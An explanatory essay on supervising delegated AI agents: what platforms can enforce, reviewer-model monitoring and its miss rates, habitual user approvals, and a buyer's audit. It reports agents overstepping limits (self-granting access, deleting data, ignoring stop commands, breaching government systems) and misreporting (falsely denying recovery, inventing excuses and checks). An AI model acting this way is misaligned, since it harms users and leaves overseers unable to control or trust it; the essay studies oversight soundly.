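Training makes good conduct more likely, but a manager who delegates the quarterly report to an assistant can't see how well the training worked. She needs a way to enforce the rules while the assistant works, or at least to check afterwards whether it broke them. Some rules are easy to enforce. If she allows $20 of computing, the platform can stop the job at $20. But no setting can make the assistant ask about everything important that her request leaves open, because the platform would have to know what those things are.

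### Who can enforce which rule

The table lists rules for the revenue report, starting with those that software can enforce alone.

| Rule | Who can enforce it | How | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the permitted tools | The platform | It blocks every other tool | Harmful use of a permitted tool |
| Spend at most $20 and stop at 5 p.m. | The platform | Spending cap and timer | Whether the assistant used the money and time well |
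| Don't change the sales records | The sales database | It gives the assistant a read-only account | Figures that the assistant copies elsewhere |
| Get approval before emailing the report | The platform and the manager | The platform holds the email until she approves it | Whether she read it |
| State important assumptions | The manager, in part | She reads the list | Assumptions missing from the list |
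| Ask when a question is worthwhile, and only then | An auditor | Test tasks with known gaps | Conduct on other tasks |
| Leave a figure blank when confidence is too low | An auditor | Comparing stated confidence with results over many answers | Whether any one statement was sincere |
| Report the work truthfully | An auditor | Comparing the report with the logs | Judgments that leave no entry in a log |

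Software can enforce a rule about an action, such as a query, a payment or an email, because the action has to pass through a system that can refuse it. Software can't enforce rules about noticing a gap, being sincerely unsure or judging a question worthwhile in the same way, because these are parts of reaching a decision and don't pass through such a system.

The application that receives an action is often the best place to refuse it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to grant the access itself, although nobody had told it to. The article recommends giving the assistant its own identity so the application can recognize it and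 refuse the change. The refusal works whether the assistant is being too helpful, has made a mistake or has read a document with hidden instructions.

### Guesses that leave no trace

The log of the bad run shows a query that starts on 1 April. It would show the same line if the assistant had considered both kinds of quarter and chosen calendar quarters for a good reason, so the manager can't tell from the log whether the assistant noticed that it had a choice.

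Anthropic met a version of this problem when it built auto mode for Claude Code, its programming assistant. In auto mode, a second model reviews the assistant's riskier actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case where a user said "cancel my job", and the assistant picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the job might belong to someone else. But the reviewing model sees only the user's messages and the assistant's commands. If a command names a job that the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the assistant looked up the name or made it up. Anthropic accepts this weakness for security reasons. Because the reviewer doesn't see the assistant's explanations or the web pages and files the assistant opens, those explanations can't persuade it, and text planted in those pages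 and files is less likely to mislead it.

A platform could require the assistant to fill in a list of assumptions before its first query. This would help when the assistant has noticed its assumptions but wouldn't otherwise report them. An assistant that hadn't noticed them could enter something trivial, such as "charts use last quarter's colors", and the platform would accept the form.

Requiring a confidence figure has a similar weakness, because the figure is one more thing the assistant writes. A single wrong answer doesn't disprove a claim to be 95 percent sure, so the manager can only judge such claims by checking many of them. Suppose she checks 20 statements that the assistant rated at 95 percent, and decides to distrust it if three or more are wrong. An assistant that is right only 85 percent of the time would still pass about 40 percent of the time. Checking 100 statements and distrusting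 the assistant at ten or more errors would cut that to less than 6 percent, but would take five times as much grading.

### Permitted steps and lost instructions

In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that oversight often operates at the wrong level. People authorize a task and software checks individual operations, but the harm appears in the outcome. A record of approvals can show dozens of permitted steps without showing their combined effect.

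Suppose the manager lets the assistant read the sales database and save files in the report folder, but has forgotten that the whole sales team can open that folder. The assistant is therefore allowed to read the July figures and to save a chart of them there. Together, these steps disclose an unaudited result to forty people, but a platform that checks each step separately would allow both. The manager would need a rule about the outcome, such as "nobody else sees these figures until I approve", and software that can check who has access to the folder.

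Huang points to a framework proposed by Google DeepMind, under which people would delegate a task only if software can verify its outcome. This would prevent many accidents, but it would also rule out delegating the commentary in the revenue report.

A limit can also get lost when one AI process hands work to another. The coordinating assistant's instructions appear to a sub-agent where a user's message normally would. Anthropic's engineers point out that every task therefore looks fully authorized from inside the sub-agent, even if the user never asked for it. Auto mode checks the task at the handover, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user wrote. It checks again when the results come back, in case something the sub-agent read misled it, but this second check only adds a warning.

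The manager might write, "Keep July out of anything other people can open until the audit is finished." The coordinator might then tell a sub-agent, "Make the July chart and save it in the report folder," without passing on the limit. If each handover preserves a given limit 95 percent of the time, a single limit survives three handovers about 86 percent of the time, and a set of five survives intact about 46 percent of the time. The platform can preserve tool lists and deadlines by copying them to each sub-agent unchanged, but a limit in free text reaches the sub-agent only if the coordinator includes it in its summary.

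A single assistant can lose an instruction too, because it can't retain everything from a long job. Huang reports that a researcher at Meta asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting her mail. It kept going after she sent stop commands from her phone, so she had to end the process by hand. If the agent's account had permission to read mail but not to delete it, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

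### Approving by habit

A platform can hold every risky action until the user approves it, but this protects her only if she reads what she approves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are for harmless commands that a careful person would also approve, so the figure on its own is little evidence that users approve requests without reading them.

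An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a programming job in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. (The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. They refused about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

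Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers stopped only six that it allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 89.6 percent. Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and a manager would probably check an email to her own department heads more carefully. Having less at stake doesn't explain why the testers did worse as the session went on.

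Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an earlier study of real use published in February 2026, analyzed millions of interactions with the company's agents. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9 percent, up from 5 percent.

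This looks more like a different way of supervising than carelessness. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. The product asks for approval of every action by default, according to the study text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so part of the change may come from users who always wanted fewer prompts and adjusted the setting. The rates don't measure whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments.

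People are also generous with their data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person made 20 decisions about sharing data for a task, with four options: always share, share but ask again next time, refuse but ask again next time, and never share. In five of the decisions, the assistant also requested data the task didn't need. Every decision came with a warning that the assistant might request unnecessary data.

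About 83 percent of participants chose "always share" at least once (the paper also gives 95 percent for what appears to be the same thing). Only 3 percent never shared anything unnecessary. Participants shared unneeded data 78 percent of the time when they thought it was necessary, and still shared it 38 percent of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. They were more careful with money, choosing "always share" in 22 percent of decisions about finance and 56 percent of those about entertainment. The choices were hypothetical, so people might be stricter with their real bank details. But the researchers had asked them about privacy beforehand, which tends to make people more cautious.

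Wu and colleagues propose reducing the number of prompts by predicting what each user would decide. Their system was right 85 percent of the time, and 94 percent when limited to its most confident predictions. It could answer routine requests and leave the user only the few that deserve her attention. But it learns from her past choices, so if she shares too much, it will learn to share too much for her. A fixed list of permissions for everyone wouldn't work well either. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a later paper that describes the same data, reports that people approved sharing one kind of data, such as location, for some apps and purposes but not others, and that few requests got the same answer from everyone.

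Having the manager approve plans may be a better use of her attention. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them but only 3 percent of its permission requests. They probably reject many plans because they want the work done differently, not because they see a danger, but they have to read a plan to disagree with it. This supports agreeing on a scope before the work begins and saving later prompts for steps such as the email.

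### Three failures in practice

By May 2026, a METR database held as many as 44 incidents in which AI agents had clearly acted against their users' intent, according to Mint. The count can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many jobs went well. Individual cases are more useful because they show where the controls failed.

In 2025, an investor was building software with a programming agent from Replit. According to Huang, who relies on a report in Fortune, the investor had set limits and written the key ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives from his database and created 4,000 fake user records. When he asked whether he could recover the data, the agent falsely said he couldn't.

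Deleting the records was a failure of both judgment and permissions. The agent's account could delete them, and an instruction in capital letters doesn't block a delete command. If the agent had worked on a copy of the database, the investor would have lost nothing that mattered, but the agent could still have misreported its work. Its false answer about recovery could have done more harm than the deletion if the investor had believed it and given up on restoring the records.

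In the second case, the user gave an agent broader permission than he realized. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent, Muse, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings in September 2026. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Muse agreed to sell his keyboard to a stranger and gave out his home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew about none of this, and the buyer left without the keyboard.

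Robb had chosen "always allow" during setup. According to Smartmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, this let Muse keep sending messages from a template that included the pickup address he had entered. He had expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer. Meta found no breach of its privacy rules, but Robb says the company promised to explain the permission more clearly.

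Muse already had a check outside the model, a system called Sentinel that decides whether each action should go ahead, stop or wait for the user's approval (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). But a check that follows users' settings can't protect them from a setting they have misunderstood.

Clearer wording would have solved only part of the problem, because permission to send messages didn't make it true that Robb was at home. Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a Greek-language account that draws on the Guardian, reports that Muse later sent the buyer an invented excuse in Robb's name. Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked some friends to test it, but it gave the address to five more people. Muse explained that it had wrongly combined two permissions, one to use the address as a pickup point and one to send automatic replies. This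 explanation is plausible, but it is no easier to verify than a stated confidence level.

The third case came from OpenAI's own tests in June 2026, when it was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. In a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI says the model had difficulty finding the information. The model then gained access to non-public parts of a government service for Medicare statistics and searched internal files for the figure. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

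The model had run into the same problem as the assistant with the growth line, and it showed poor judgment in not reporting that it couldn't find a published figure. The test design was also at fault, because it gave a model without full safeguards a live connection to other people's systems. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and supplies stored copies of web pages instead. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation also gained unauthorized access to systems owned by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

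The Australian case also shows that a log helps little if nobody reads it in time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The breach took place on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September. That email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials such as passwords, but OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

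### Hard limits and what they cost

These cases strongly support putting limits outside the model. The investor's capital letters, the Meta researcher's stop commands and Robb's order about his address all depended on the agent to obey, and it didn't. A database that blocks deletions keeps its data even when an agent disobeys. Operating system makers are starting to add such limits. In October 2026, Apple announced new controls for Macs because agents were getting broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding it.

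Hard limits also make an assistant less useful. If the platform cuts off the web, the revenue assistant can't send company figures to a stranger's site, but it also can't look up an accounting rule. Anthropic calls sandboxes (environments closed off from outside systems) safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

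A limit that gets in the way too often may also reduce safety, because people switch it off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks disabled. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. Suppose a strict control stops 99 percent of dangerous actions but a quarter of users disable it, while a looser one stops 89 percent and everyone leaves it on. The strict control stops only about 74 percent overall. It does better than the looser one only if fewer than about one user in ten disables it. An employer can prevent staff from disabling the strict control by locking the setting, but the control will then block more legitimate work.

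Defenders of judgment reply that no list of limits can cover every case. Robb's keyboard is an example, since nobody writes a rule against telling a buyer that the seller is at home. Auto mode tries to deal with such cases by having the second model compare each action with the user's request. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked this because the role went far beyond the request.

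The reviewing model makes mistakes of its own. When Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' assistants, the model needlessly blocked 0.4 percent. At that rate, about a third of 100-action jobs would have at least one needless block. These blocks do little harm, because the assistant can usually find another way to do the task, and auto mode turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. But the model also missed 17 percent of the 52 actions in which an assistant had really exceeded its instructions. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

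In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. A second model therefore still has to judge whether permission for one thing also covers another, which Muse got wrong. The second model does have the advantage that it isn't also trying to finish the job.

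Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those in which users approved actions themselves and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to work in, and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans. The figures above all come from programming, so the published results can't show how well the reviewer judges whether a manager would want an email sent.

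Hard limits are most justified where an action is irreversible or harms someone who never agreed to the risk. Those limits seldom obstruct ordinary work, and the damage without them can be large. Anthropic partly follows this approach, since auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the company. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For routine steps, a reviewing model seems better than many prompts that the user approves without reading.

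*Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants policymakers to focus on letting people intervene instead of imposing rigid controls. But the OpenClaw case shows that intervention itself needs a rigid control, a stop button that ends the process without the agent's cooperation.

### An audit that a buyer could run

A company can't inspect an assistant's judgment before buying it, but it can test that judgment on tasks with known gaps. It should choose jobs its staff really do and prepare two versions of each, one with everything the assistant needs and one missing an important detail that only the user can supply, such as which quarter they mean. The requests should be as short as the ones staff normally write, with no hint that something may be missing. The tests should run on copies, with invented recipients and no connection to live systems.

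An employee then plays the user and counts two kinds of mistake: needless questions, which the assistant asks when the instructions are already complete, and missing questions, where it neither asks about a gap in the instructions nor reports it. For each task with incomplete instructions, the company should decide beforehand whether a clearly stated assumption would be good enough.

Suppose the company tests two assistants on 40 pairs of tasks, with one incomplete and one complete task in each pair. Assistant A asks a question in 36 of the incomplete tasks and 20 of the complete ones, so it misses 4 needed questions and asks 20 needless ones. Assistant B asks in 24 of the incomplete tasks and 2 of the complete ones, so it misses 16 needed questions and asks 2 needless ones. Which assistant is better depends on how often real requests are incomplete. Half the tasks in the test are, but the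 share may be far lower in practice. The table assumes that every question takes ten minutes and every missed question loses four hours.

| Requests with a serious gap | Time lost per 100 requests with A | Time lost per 100 requests with B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | about 10 hours | about 6 hours |
| 10 in 100 | 13 hours | about 18 hours |

The two are equal when about 6 percent of requests have a serious gap. The company can estimate its own figure by reading a sample of past requests. It should be cautious about small differences, since 4 missing questions in 40 tasks could reflect a true rate from about 4 to 23 percent.

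In a few extra tasks, the missing detail should be in a file that the assistant can open. Asking about it is then unnecessary, so the results show whether the assistant checks the available files before asking a question.

Next, the auditor compares what the assistant reported with a log of what it did, which the assistant must not be able to edit. Every claim about the work should match a log entry, and the assistant should have reported every logged action that affected something outside its own drafts. For the revenue report, the comparison might look like this.

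| What the report says | What the log shows | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "I searched the finance archive for last year's ledger" | Six searches of the archive | Accurate |
| "I checked the total against this year's ledger" | The assistant never opened that ledger | Invented check |
| Nothing | The assistant copied the draft to a shared folder at 3:42 p.m. | Unreported action |
| "Q2 means May to July, as in the last six reports" | It opened only one earlier report | Overstated evidence |

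The invented check is the most serious of these, because the manager would rely on it instead of checking herself. A total can be correct even though nobody checked it, so the auditor should count false claims about the work separately from wrong results.

The limits need testing too. Biometric Update's article suggests running the same request three ways, and the company could adapt this test to the email. In a normal run, the manager approves the email and it goes out. In the second, she is away, the deadline is close, and the assistant tries to send it without approval. The mail system should refuse, and nothing should reach the recipients. In the third, the connection drops just after the email goes out, so the assistant gets no confirmation and tries again. The department heads should still receive only one copy. If the job uses sub-agents, the auditor should also check that their instructions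 include every limit in the original request.

The company can test its own staff as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally replacing the text of a harmless approval request with something nobody should approve, and making sure approving it has no effect. If most people approve it, the company shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard. It should keep the test tasks private and repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the model, since a new version may ask less often or report its work less accurately.
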